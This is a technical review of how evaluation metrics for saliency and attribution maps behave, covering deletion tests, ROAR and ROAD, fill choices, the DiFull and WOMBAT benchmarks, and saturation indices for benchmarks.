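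Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, found a clear sign of the second effect when they removed pixels from ImageNet pictures and recorded the outputs of VGG-16. At first, removing random pixels lowered the class score faster than removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, which form one solid region. The best methods in their comparison were the gradient, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, all of which tend to pick isolated pixels, as a random order does.

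They then combined the two by removing pixels at random from within the top 15,000 to 30,000 pixels of the Grad-CAM map. This lowered the score faster than either plain Grad-CAM or a fully random order. Grad-CAM's region therefore seems to contain important evidence, but scattering the removed pixels also lowers the score in itself. A comparison between a fine-grained and a coarse method partly measures this scattering effect.

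The scattered pixels need not be random to have this effect. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, filled removed pixels with a simple inpainting algorithm, which guesses them from their surroundings. Integrated gradients produced by far the fastest drop at the start, but its curve then levelled off. For one picture of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, the network lost most of its confidence after 10% of the pixels were removed, although the dog looked almost intact. They compare the result to an adversarial example, an image with tiny changes that fool a network. Integrated gradients had arguably found the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, but not everything the network could use to recognise the dog. A score based only on the early part of the curve would miss this.

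### ROAR: retraining the network

If the trouble is that the network has never seen images with missing pixels, one solution is to train it on them. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has three steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the mean colour.
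3. Train a new network on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The tester repeats this for several shares of the pixels and compares the accuracy with that of a network trained after random removal. A larger drop in accuracy means a better map. Many popular attribution methods did no better than random removal.

Images with missing pixels are now part of the new network's training data, but the maps explain the original network, and the new one can learn to use evidence that the original did not. If a picture shows the same clue twice and the original network used only one copy, a faithful map marks that copy. Once it is removed, the new network learns to use the other. The new network can also learn to infer an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, so ROAR may favour blurred maps, which cause whole areas to be removed.

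Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, AAAI 2026) identified another problem, which comes from the signs of the scores. ROAR removes pixels from the highest score downwards, so pixels with large negative scores stay in the image longest. These pixels often lie on the object, and their scores can be negative because they support a competing class more strongly than the right one. A retrained network can still use them to recognise the object.

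A pixel can get a negative score even if it supports the right class. Suppose two classes start with equal outputs, so each has a probability of 50%. A pixel then raises the output for the right class by 1 and the output for its rival by 2. The probability of the right class falls to 27%, so a method that explains the probability should give the pixel a negative score.

Cai and colleagues tested the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on three small image collections. With 90% of the pixels removed, all three did worse than random under ROAR. They then tried several changes:

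- **Ranking by absolute value.** This removes strongly negative pixels early, along with strongly positive ones.
- **Keeping the top pixels.** The tester removes the lowest-ranked pixels first and retrains. High accuracy now means a good map.
- **Fine-tuning.** The tester adjusts the original network a little and does not train a new one. In the cheapest version, only the final layer changes, which took about a hundredth of the computing time of full retraining.

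When Cai and colleagues kept the top pixels, integrated gradients came first on all three collections, whether they retrained or fine-tuned. They take this as evidence for their version of the test because theory favours integrated gradients, but that reasoning is somewhat circular. They also filled the removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, which may have helped it. The results on larger networks are more reassuring, because the expected winner did not always do well. On a measure that combines the keeping and removing versions, the area between their accuracy curves, integrated gradients scored 21.5 on ResNet-50 but only 3.3 on Swin, a transformer, where its curves were almost the same as those of a random order.

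### ROAD: hiding which pixels are missing

Retraining creates a different problem, because the new network can learn from where pixels were removed. For example, a network might classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, which ROAR then covers in grey. The new network can no longer use the object itself, but it can use the position of the grey patch to get the right answer. Its accuracy therefore stays high, and the good map gets a bad score.

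Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, described this leak with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A tells us about B. Let C be the class, R the set of removed pixels and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | R) + I(R; C) − I(R; C | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the shape of the removed area. The third term compensates for the second, but it vanishes if the altered image shows which pixels are missing, as with a fixed fill colour.

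The leak was large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, but showed it only black-and-white images marking the pixels a method had selected. When integrated gradients with SmoothGrad selected the pixels, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures.

ROAD ("remove and debias") fills in the removed pixels so that the gaps are hard to spot. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, the averages form a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. ROAD then adds a little random noise to hide the regularity of the filled-in pixels, and runs the original network on the resulting images instead of retraining it.

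The evaluation ranked eight attribution methods in several ways and calculated the rank correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relation.

| Rankings compared | Fixed fill colour | Infilling from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most vs. least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most vs. least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
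| With vs. without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With vs. without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the two removal orders gave unrelated rankings. For example, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad was the best of four variants in one order and the worst in the other. With the new infilling, it was the best in both. Retraining no longer changed the ranking much, so skipping it seems reasonable. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

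Versions of a test could share a bias even if they agree. All eight methods were variants of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, so the correlations may be different for a more varied set.

### The choice of fill value

Every removal test has to replace the missing pixels with something, and the choice affects the result. In a linear model, replacing pixel i with a fill value c lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − c), where xᵢ is the pixel's original value and wᵢ is its weight. Integrated gradients with baseline c gives the pixel the same score. So for any constant fill in a linear model, integrated gradients with the matching baseline ranks the pixels perfectly.

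If the weights are again 4, 3, 2 and 1 but the first input is lowered to 0.6, a fill value of 0 gives contributions of 2.4, 3, 2 and 1, so the first pixel ranks second. A fill value of 0.5 gives 0.4, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so the same pixel ranks last, but neither ranking is wrong, as with different baselines.

Picard and colleagues also considered a fill that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead of replacing it. The effect then depends only on the pixel's weight, so the best order comes from the gradient rather than input×gradient. They conclude from their proof that the pixels with the largest weights should go first. But this noise is positive on average, so in the all-ones example it raises the output from 10 to 15, and altering the smallest weights first gives the lowest deletion area. Either way, changing the fill can change which method is best, even for the simplest model.

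To test this in practice, they ran the deletion test on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 images. They used 11 fills, including black, the average colour, random noise, shuffled pixels, and versions that scramble the image's spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed considerably from one fill to another, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a suitable fill.

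The ranking from insertion was much more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't consider it more trustworthy. They measured how much each altered image differed from normal images by comparing the network's internal responses to them. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that differed greatly from normal ones, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. Insertion begins with an image that is all fill, so it may mainly reward methods that quickly make the image look normal again. Other researchers had suggested subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but this did not make the ranking stable.

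Removing larger pieces may make the ranking depend less on the fill. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared four fills on 2,000 ImageNet pictures in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*. The rank correlation between fills was sometimes below 0.2 for pixel flipping, but always above 0.85 for a version that removes patches of 14 × 14 pixels. However, both tests gave a good rank to a purely random map on ResNet-50, so a ranking can be stable across fills and still be wrong.

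Picard and colleagues propose a fill made for the network under test. They argue that a good fill should remove information without making the image too unfamiliar, and none of the 11 fills did both well. For some of them, the network assigned a class with high confidence to an image that contained only the fill. Picard and colleagues instead use an optimiser to find an image that brings the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, so the final layer receives almost no signal. The optimiser keeps the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the data set, which makes the image look more like a natural picture. Parts of this image then cover the removed pixels.

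This fill removed more information than the others at a given level of unfamiliarity. It is also the same for every photograph, which Picard and colleagues consider essential. They give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map ranks the snow first, but an inpainting program would replace the missing snow with more snow, and the network's output would barely change. ROAD's infilling could have a similar problem because it also reconstructs missing pixels from their surroundings, and a fill that hides the gap better is likely to restore more of the original evidence.

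## Why do several gradient-based methods score near the ceiling?

On some tests, input×gradient, integrated gradients and several related methods all score close to the maximum. This is partly because some of these methods compute the same map under certain conditions, and partly because of the tests themselves.

### Methods that compute the same map

For a linear model, f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, the gradient for pixel i is wᵢ whatever the image, so input×gradient gives the pixel a score of wᵢxᵢ. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline averages the gradient along the line from 0 to x, and the average of a constant is the constant itself:

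aᵢ = xᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂f(αx)/∂xᵢ dα = xᵢ ∫₀¹ wᵢ dα = wᵢxᵢ

The two maps are identical. Setting pixel i to zero also lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, so occluding one pixel at a time produces the same map. All three methods therefore get the same score on any test. Adding a constant bias to the model changes none of the maps, because it cancels out of all three calculations.

Input×gradient and integrated gradients are also equal for ReLU networks without bias terms. Multiplying the image by a positive number α multiplies the input of every ReLU by α, so no unit switches on or off. Therefore f(αx) = αf(x), and the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x. Integrated gradients again averages a constant gradient. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove this in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, along with a more general result: if f(αx) = αᵏf(x), integrated gradients equals input×gradient divided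 by k. The earlier example x₁x₂ has k = 2, so at (1, 1) input×gradient gives each feature 1 and integrated gradients gives each ½. Halving a map does not change its score on any pointing or pixel-ranking test, so the two methods still tie.

Bias terms inside a network break the equality between input×gradient and integrated gradients. *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs* (2022) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so input×gradient returns 0. Integrated gradients returns 1 because the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2.

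A full ReLU network behaves like a longer version of this example. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that the path from the baseline to the image crosses a series of regions, each with a constant gradient. If a share ℓᵣ of the path lies in region r, where the gradient for pixel i is gᵣᵢ, integrated gradients with a zero baseline assigns pixel i the score xᵢ Σᵣ ℓᵣgᵣᵢ. Input×gradient uses only the gradient in the last region, so the two maps are similar to the extent that the earlier gradients resemble the last one.

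In ordinary networks the biases are too important to ignore. Wang and colleagues report that the bias part of a network's output alone was enough to classify more than 30% of the test pictures in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that implicit biases, which come from components such as batch normalisation, are often much larger than explicit ones. Hesse and colleagues found that networks built without biases were only slightly less accurate in two applications, but most networks in use have them. For networks with biases, the equality is only a reason to expect similar maps.

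Other pairs of methods coincide under narrower conditions. For example, Sarpong and Commey note that one version of DeepLIFT approaches integrated gradients as the difference between the input and a reference input shrinks. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activations on these two inputs.

Methods that share a formula also share its weaknesses. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that integrated gradients with a zero baseline assigns almost no attribution to pixels whose values are near zero, so its maps mostly fail to highlight dark objects. Input×gradient also multiplies by the pixel value xᵢ, so it must have the same problem. If both methods do well on a set of bright objects, the second result adds little information to the first.

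### A score that the test guarantees

Some tests give a group of methods a near-perfect score whatever the details of their maps. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) introduced the clearest case, a variant of the grid pointing game called DiFull ("fully disconnected"). Unlike in the ordinary grid game, each picture goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so the output for a class depends only on the pixels in its own cell.

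For any pixel p outside that cell, this means

∂f/∂xₚ = 0

at every point on any path from a baseline to the image. The gradient of p is zero, and so is its product with the pixel value. Integrated gradients averages zeros. All the positive mass of the map therefore lies in the right cell, and the localisation score, the share of positive mass in that cell, is

L = (mass in the cell) / (mass in the cell + 0) = 1

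The only requirement is that at least one pixel in the cell has a positive score. Shuffling the scores within the cell would ruin the map, but L would still be 1.

The measurements match this derivation. Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method on VGG11 and ResNet-18, using 2 × 2 grids. They describe the gradient, guided backpropagation, input×gradient and integrated gradients as near-perfect at all the layers they tried. These methods were perfect at the input layer, but at deeper layers, enlarging the coarser maps spread a little mass across the cell borders.

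On the ordinary grid game, the same methods did little better than chance when applied at the input. Disconnecting the cells thus raised the methods' scores from near the bottom of the scale to the top. The score is still informative, because a method that marks disconnected pixels is certainly wrong about them. In an extended version of the study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) call a high score necessary but not sufficient for a good method, and describe the test as a "coarse sanity check".

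Several methods fail this check. Rao and colleagues put pictures of the same class in the top left and bottom right cells, although only one of them could affect the output being explained. Grad-CAM marked both because it applies its averaged weights everywhere, including in cells where the gradient is zero. Most related methods failed in the same way, but Layer-CAM, which keeps a separate gradient for each position, passed. RISE placed its attribution well for about half the images and poorly for the rest, because its random masks often cover pixels in several cells, and those pixels then get equal credit.

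Occlusion scored nearly perfectly even though it does not use gradients. Covering a patch in a disconnected cell leaves the output unchanged, so the patch scores zero. Pixels in a disconnected cell get credit only when the patch also covers part of a connected cell.

LRP also scored near 1, but its result depends on how the network is written. Rao and colleagues added two neurons that collect the activations from the disconnected cells, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. Their effects cancel, so the network computes the same function as before. But the LRP rule that counts only positive contributions leaves out the negative neuron and sends almost all of the relevance through the positive one into the disconnected cells. This change does not affect the gradient methods because they depend only on the function the network computes, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues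 call implementation invariance.

### Tasks with little to get wrong

A method may also score well because the model it explains is simple. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built a benchmark in which the correct attribution follows from a formula. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points, and computed a response for each map by adding up one function per point:

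F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Every Cᵢ is made of straight segments with different slopes. It equals zero at xᵢ = 0, so the true contribution of point i relative to a zero baseline is Cᵢ(xᵢ).

No grid point changes the effect of any other, which removes the main difficulty in dividing credit among them. For the exact function F, integrated gradients adds up the slope of Cᵢ from 0 to xᵢ and gets the correct contribution, Cᵢ(xᵢ). Occlusion is also correct, because setting one input to zero lowers the output by Cᵢ(xᵢ). Input×gradient can be wrong where the slope changes. If Cᵢ has slope 1 up to xᵢ = 1 and slope 3 beyond it, the true contribution at xᵢ = 2 is 4, but input×gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6.

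Mamalakis and colleagues then trained a ReLU network to predict the response, and it explained just over 99% of the variance on new maps. Across 100,000 test maps, input×gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and one version of LRP all had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions. That version of LRP is equivalent to input×gradient here, so only three of the four leading methods are distinct.

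The gradient and SmoothGrad had average correlations close to zero. They return the slope at each point, which does not depend on whether the temperature there is above or below normal, whereas the contribution usually changes sign between the two. The gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution, so its low correlation does not make it wrong.

*WOMBAT*, a benchmark for explaining predictions about molecules, also fixes the model. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of its 14 neural networks by hand so that each detects one chemical motif, a particular arrangement of atoms. The networks made no errors on millions of molecules. The maps score atoms instead of pixels, and the mask contains every atom in the motif. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen atom in the mask ranks above a randomly chosen atom outside it, with ties counting half.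 Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5.

Each network has two alternative final steps. One outputs the maximum over all atoms, and the other combines the atoms into an output that levels off at 1 once the motif is present. In the table below, a motif counts as perfect if the method ranked the atoms correctly in every tested molecule that contains it.

| Method | Mean AUROC, maximum | Perfect motifs (of 14), maximum | Mean AUROC, capped at 1 | Perfect motifs (of 14), capped at 1 |
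|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.972 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Input×gradient | 0.971 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 1 | 0.999 | 11 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 2 | 0.989 | 2 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0 | 0.894 | 0 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0 | 0.536 | 1 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0 | 0.536 | 0 |

With the maximum, the three gradient-based methods are practically tied. Input×gradient and integrated gradients have the same AUROC, to three decimals, on 13 of the 14 motifs. Ties are more likely because the inputs are all ones and zeros, and multiplying a gradient by 1 leaves it unchanged. All three methods beat the specialised explainers for molecules by a wide margin. Shapley value sampling, which averages the effect of adding features in random orders, has a higher mean than any of them. But the comparison is a little uneven, because Matuszek and colleagues tested this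 slower method on at most 100 molecules containing each motif, and the gradient methods on up to 10,000.

The capped version separates integrated gradients from the other two methods. Once the output has levelled off, its gradient is zero, so the gradient and input×gradient return empty maps and score exactly at chance. Integrated gradients again avoids this most extreme form of gradient saturation.

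Systematic errors remain even at a mean AUROC of 0.999. On one motif, integrated gradients ranked the atoms wrongly in about 15% of molecules. The method runs the network on scaled-down copies of the molecule, in which the network's counts of neighbouring atoms become fractional. A carbon atom outside the motif can increase one of these counts and raise the output, even though it doesn't affect the prediction for the real molecule. Matuszek and colleagues exploited this weakness by rebuilding one of the networks with extra layers that pass redundant messages between neighbours. The predictions stayed the same and the mean AUROC of integrated gradients was still 0.97, but its ranking was perfect for only 7.6% of molecules.

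Matuszek and colleagues strongly advise against using the benchmark as a leaderboard. Their networks filter out most of the influence of irrelevant atoms, and they suspect that integrated gradients would make more errors on networks that filter out less of it.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Papers usually apply Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and integrated gradients at the pixels, so Grad-CAM explains only the last step of the network, while integrated gradients explains all of it. To compare them fairly, Rao and colleagues split the network in two, treated the first part as fixed preprocessing, and applied every method to the second part.

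At the input pixels, input×gradient and integrated gradients scored poorly on the ordinary grid game, and Grad-CAM did even worse, with a median below the 0.25 that a uniform map would score. At the last convolutional layer, input×gradient, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion all scored well and about the same, so Grad-CAM's usual advantage over the other two gradient-based methods essentially disappeared.

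For ResNet-18, the tie follows almost directly from the earlier result for linear models. Only average pooling and one linear layer come after its last convolutional layer. If the feature maps Aₖ have n positions p, the class score is

f = (1/n) Σₚ Σₖ wₖAₖ(p) + b

f is linear in the feature maps, so input×gradient and integrated gradients from zero both give position p the score (1/n) Σₖ wₖAₖ(p). Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, but the gradient is wₖ/n at every position, so the sum is the same. Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, which the grid score ignores. The three methods must therefore tie, apart from small effects of enlarging the maps. This probably also explains why Grad-CAM and gradient × activation nearly tie in Rebuffi and colleagues' pointing tests with ResNet-50. VGG networks have several layers with ReLUs and biases after the last convolution, so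 the methods agree only approximately on them.

The plain gradient scores below the tied methods. In the formula above, it is the same at every position, so its map is uniform and scores 0.25. RISE and several methods related to Grad-CAM also did worse than the leading group.

The extended study found the same trends on seven convolutional networks. Input×gradient and integrated gradients improved steadily from the pixels to the last layer, while Grad-CAM scored poorly until close to the last layer. One form of LRP scored highly at every depth, but only with rules that favour positive contributions; it scored poorly at the pixels with rules that treat positive and negative contributions almost equally. Rao and colleagues think the successful rules mostly carry the signs of the last layer's attributions back to the image. If so, LRP's high score at the pixels depends largely on how well the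 last layer separates the cells, and the method leaves out negative evidence from the layers in between.

A near-ceiling score at the last layer is therefore weak evidence that a method can explain the whole network. Scores at different depths are also only weakly correlated. Across individual grid images, the rank correlation between integrated gradients' score at the pixels and Grad-CAM's score at the last layer was 0.34 on VGG11 and 0.18 on ResNet-18.

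### One score for many different maps

Two methods can also tie when their maps are quite different, because a score depends on very little of the information in a map. In the pointing game, if the object covers a fifth of a 50,176-pixel image, the map's highest point can fall on any of the object's roughly 10,000 pixels without changing the result.

Averaging over images hides further differences. Suppose two methods each hit 90% of the objects. They may miss the same 10%, or they may miss entirely different objects and agree on only 80%. The averages are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the individual results.

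Ranking scores such as AUROC also discard the size of the gaps between atoms' scores. On a molecule with two motif atoms, the AUROC is 1 whether those atoms score 0.9 and 0.8 against 0.1 for all the others, or 0.51 and 0.50 against 0.49. A user who doesn't know the mask could easily find the motif in the first map but would probably fail in the second. Matuszek and colleagues point out that a perfect AUROC on their benchmark guarantees that some threshold separates the two groups, but doesn't help anyone find it.

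When Rao and colleagues tried to sort the gradient-based maps on DiFull from best to worst, all the maps had the same score. They had to break the ties by the total attribution in the right cell.

### Why the practical ceiling can lie below 100%

A method's room for improvement depends on the highest score a faithful map could get, which may be well below 100%.

Model errors are one reason the ceiling can be below 100%. The pointing game includes objects that the classifier failed to recognise, and a faithful map need not peak on those. If the classifier misses 10% of the objects and a faithful map hits half of these by luck, the ceiling is 95%. Grid tests usually avoid this problem by using easy pictures. *B-cos Networks* (2022) uses the pictures that the network classifies most confidently in each class, and Rao and colleagues require a confidence of at least 0.99. This brings the ceiling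 closer to 100%, but the results then apply only to pictures that the model classifies very confidently.

The geoscience benchmark gives an idea of how much model error can lower scores. Mamalakis and colleagues also fitted a linear regression, which explained 65% of the variance in the response. Input×gradient is exact for a linear model, yet its maps had an average correlation of only 0.55 with the true contributions. The whole shortfall comes from the difference between the regression and the true function. Mamalakis and colleagues say that maps for their neural network cannot reach a correlation of 1 either, because the network only approximates the function. The leading methods' score of 0.8 may therefore be close to the practical ceiling. The ceiling could be this low even for a network that predicts the response almost perfectly, because neighbouring temperatures are strongly correlated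 and shifting credit between them has little effect on the predictions.

Annotation errors can lower the highest possible score. A missing or misplaced box turns a correct hit into a miss. A loose box has little effect on the best possible pointing score, but it lowers the best possible score when a test compares the top pixels with the whole mask. Suppose a box covers 10% of the image and the object fills 60% of the box. A map that ranks every object pixel first and orders the rest at random has a relevance rank accuracy of about 0.62, even if the model uses only the object.

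A mask can also include too much even when its outlines are exact. *WOMBAT*'s masks contain every copy of a motif in the molecule. When the final step is a maximum, the gradient reaches only one copy. If that copy produces a higher value than the others, the output depends on it alone, and a map that marks only this copy is arguably faithful. In a molecule with two copies of equal size, such a map ranks half of the motif atoms above the atoms outside the mask and ties the other half with them. Ties count as ½, so the AUROC is 0.75. This may explain much of the gap between the gradient methods' mean of 0.97 and a perfect score.

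Finally, the model may use evidence outside the marked region. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two dogs of different breeds, in which features of one dog also raised the score for the other breed. If a third of the positive evidence for a breed lies in the other dog's cell, a faithful map scores 0.67 on the ordinary grid game. Rao and colleagues found that in many apparent failures on this test, the map highlighted features that the network may have used. Similarly, one classifier recognised horses by a source tag that appears in about a fifth of the horse pictures. A faithful map that peaked on the tag in all of these pictures could not score above roughly 80% on horses in the pointing game, so a method that scored 90% would have pointed to the horse instead of the tag in some of them.

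## When is a benchmark saturated, and what can it still tell us?

A benchmark can have scores above 90% without being saturated, because a large test set may still show that a method at 92% is better than one at 90%. It can be saturated at 80% if no method could score higher.

### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated only if its best entries are statistically tied and their scores are close to the ceiling. It calls a benchmark stagnated if the best entries are tied at a lower level, where a better entry may still score higher. The tie may come from noisy scoring, an insensitive test, a weakness that all current entries share, or faults in the test. One of the paper's examples is SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark on which OpenAI found that many frequently failed tasks had checks that rejected correct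 solutions.

Faithfulness correlation is a clear example of a saliency test that has stagnated. It alters small sets of pixels and checks whether altering sets with higher attribution scores changes the output more. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) included it among the tests it used to compare 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. A perfect score is 1, but every method averaged between −0.07 and 0.09 on every classifier, and a statistical test found no consistent difference between the methods (p = 0.57). The study used the default of altering 224 values at a time, less than half a percent of the image, so other settings might give clearer results.

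To tell saturation from stagnation, we need to know the ceiling, which we can't work out from the scores alone. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) argues that each language task has its own ceiling, which depends on how much of the right answer rests on information missing from the question. Mathematics benchmarks with tightly bunched scores had near-perfect top scores, while scores on most writing benchmarks were bunched well below the maximum. Majumdar takes this as a sign that writing tasks have lower ceilings, but the writing scores could also have stagnated.

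The same problem arises for saliency maps. The source tag limits faithful methods to about 80% on horses. If five of them tied at that score, they would have reached the ceiling, but someone who didn't know about the tag would call the benchmark stagnated.

A benchmark near its ceiling can also still separate the entries. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rated 158 language-model benchmarks from 0 to 1 on how well they separate models and on how much headroom they have left. The two ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.46. Tau2-bench-Telecom, a test of conversational agents, got 0.90 for separation and 0.11 for headroom. However, the separation rating covers all the models, not only the best ones.

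### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index between 0 and 1. Let s₁ be the best score on a benchmark, s_k the k-th best and n the number of test items. They use k = 5. For a score that is an average over the items, such as accuracy, the standard error is approximately

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / n_eff), where n_eff = n^α

The standard error is the typical amount a score would change on a newly drawn test set of the same kind. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. Its default of 0.5 makes the effective sample size n_eff equal to √n. Akhtar and colleagues chose this default because their benchmarks range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand items. With the full n, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever count as saturated.

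The standard error of the gap between the best and the k-th best entry is

SE_Δ = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s_k)²)

Dividing the gap by this standard error gives the normalised range R, and the index S follows from it:

R = (s₁ − s_k) / SE_Δ

S = exp(−R²)

If the scores are equal, R is 0 and S is 1. A gap of one standard error gives an S of 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues label the index "very low" below 0.01, "low" from 0.01 to 0.3, "moderate" from 0.3 to 0.7, "high" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "very high" above 0.9.

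On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the five best language models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. With n_eff = √500, or about 22, the standard error of the gap is 3.4 points. R is therefore 0.30 and S is 0.92, which is very high.

The index measures how close the best scores are to each other, not how close they are to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues estimate the ceiling as the best observed score, so the best entry is always at the ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, higher than that of MATH-500, although its top scores are only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench's plateau as stagnation.

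The labels also don't match an ordinary significance test. The usual threshold for 95% confidence is an R of 1.96, where S is only 0.02. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, R is 1.23, so the top five models do not differ significantly by this test. But S is 0.22, which counts as low saturation.

### Results for 60 language-model benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues built the index for language models and applied it to 60 text benchmarks. The index was high or very high for 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high.

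The most consistent predictors of saturation were the benchmark's age and the size of its test set. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age remained one of the clearest predictors in a regression that included the other properties. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to have lower saturation, partly because the formula gives a larger test set a lower index even if the scores stay the same.

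Some popular safeguards made no clear difference. Benchmarks with private test data were about as saturated as public ones, although only four had private data. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks written by experts, however, were less saturated than others of similar age.

These findings may not hold for saliency tests. A language model can improve on an old benchmark because the questions have ended up in its training data, whereas most attribution methods have no training data. Researchers can still tune a method's layer, settings and blurring to a familiar test, so a test's age could matter here too, but nobody seems to have measured this. The formula requires only a list of scores and the number of test items, so we can apply it to saliency tests by analogy, with attribution methods in place of language models and maps in place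 of answers.

### An invented pointing-game leaderboard

Suppose the best attribution method scores 0.92 on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, and the fifth-best scores 0.90. For simplicity, assume one map per image and a plain average over images. Then s₁(1 − s₁) is 0.0736 and s₅(1 − s₅) is 0.09, which add up to 0.1636. The standard error of the gap is the square root of 0.1636 / n_eff.

| | Default (α = 0.5) | Full test set (α = 1) |
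|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 70 | 4,952 |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.048 | 0.0057 |
| R | 0.41 | 3.5 |
| Index | 0.84 | 0.000006 |
| Label | High | Very low |

The same scores make the benchmark highly saturated under one noise model and not saturated at all under the other. Labels also changed for most of the benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues studied: only 18% kept the same label when α went from 0.5 to 1. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

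The index also depends on how many entries it includes. In Rebuffi and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-50, the top three methods scored 90.7%, 90.3% and 90.2%, and the next two scored 84.5% and 83.9%. With the default α, the index is 0.99 for the top three and 0.23 for the top five, so the label drops from "very high" to "low".

### Choosing a noise model

The default of √n is a compromise for comparing benchmarks of very different sizes, and is not based on measurements of their noise. Anyone who wants to know whether the five methods in the example really differ has to justify a value of n_eff.

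In the example, the two-point gap is not significant at the 95% level if n_eff is below about 1,570. The index becomes "high" only if n_eff is below about 146, which would require the 4,952 photographs to contain less information than about 146 independent ones.

n_eff should be somewhat below the full number of maps because the real pointing game averages over classes, so the rare classes add noise. For example, if ten classes had 100 maps each and ten had 400, n_eff for the 5,000 maps would be about 3,200 in a plain average. Near-duplicate photographs would reduce it further. However, every method runs on the same images and methods tend to fail on the same difficult ones, which cancels some of the noise and lets a paired test detect smaller gaps than the formula suggests. n_eff remains far above 70 after these adjustments, so the two-point gap is probably real for a claim about one network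 and one kind of photograph.

A claim that one method is better in general needs a different noise model, because testing more images can't make up for testing only one network. Nishankar and colleagues found that the ranking of methods by pointing score differed greatly between classifiers, with an average rank correlation of 0.35. They therefore treated the eight classifiers as the sample, even though each score was based on 1,000 images. With 11 methods, two had to differ by 5.34 places in average rank to count as significantly different. SmoothGrad had the best average rank, but it was significantly ahead of only the gradient and input×gradient, and statistically tied with the other eight methods.

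With a realistic n_eff, R is a better guide than the labels. If five methods were equally good and their errors were independent, R would average about 1.6 by chance alone. That corresponds to an index of 0.07, so a perfect tie would usually look like low saturation.

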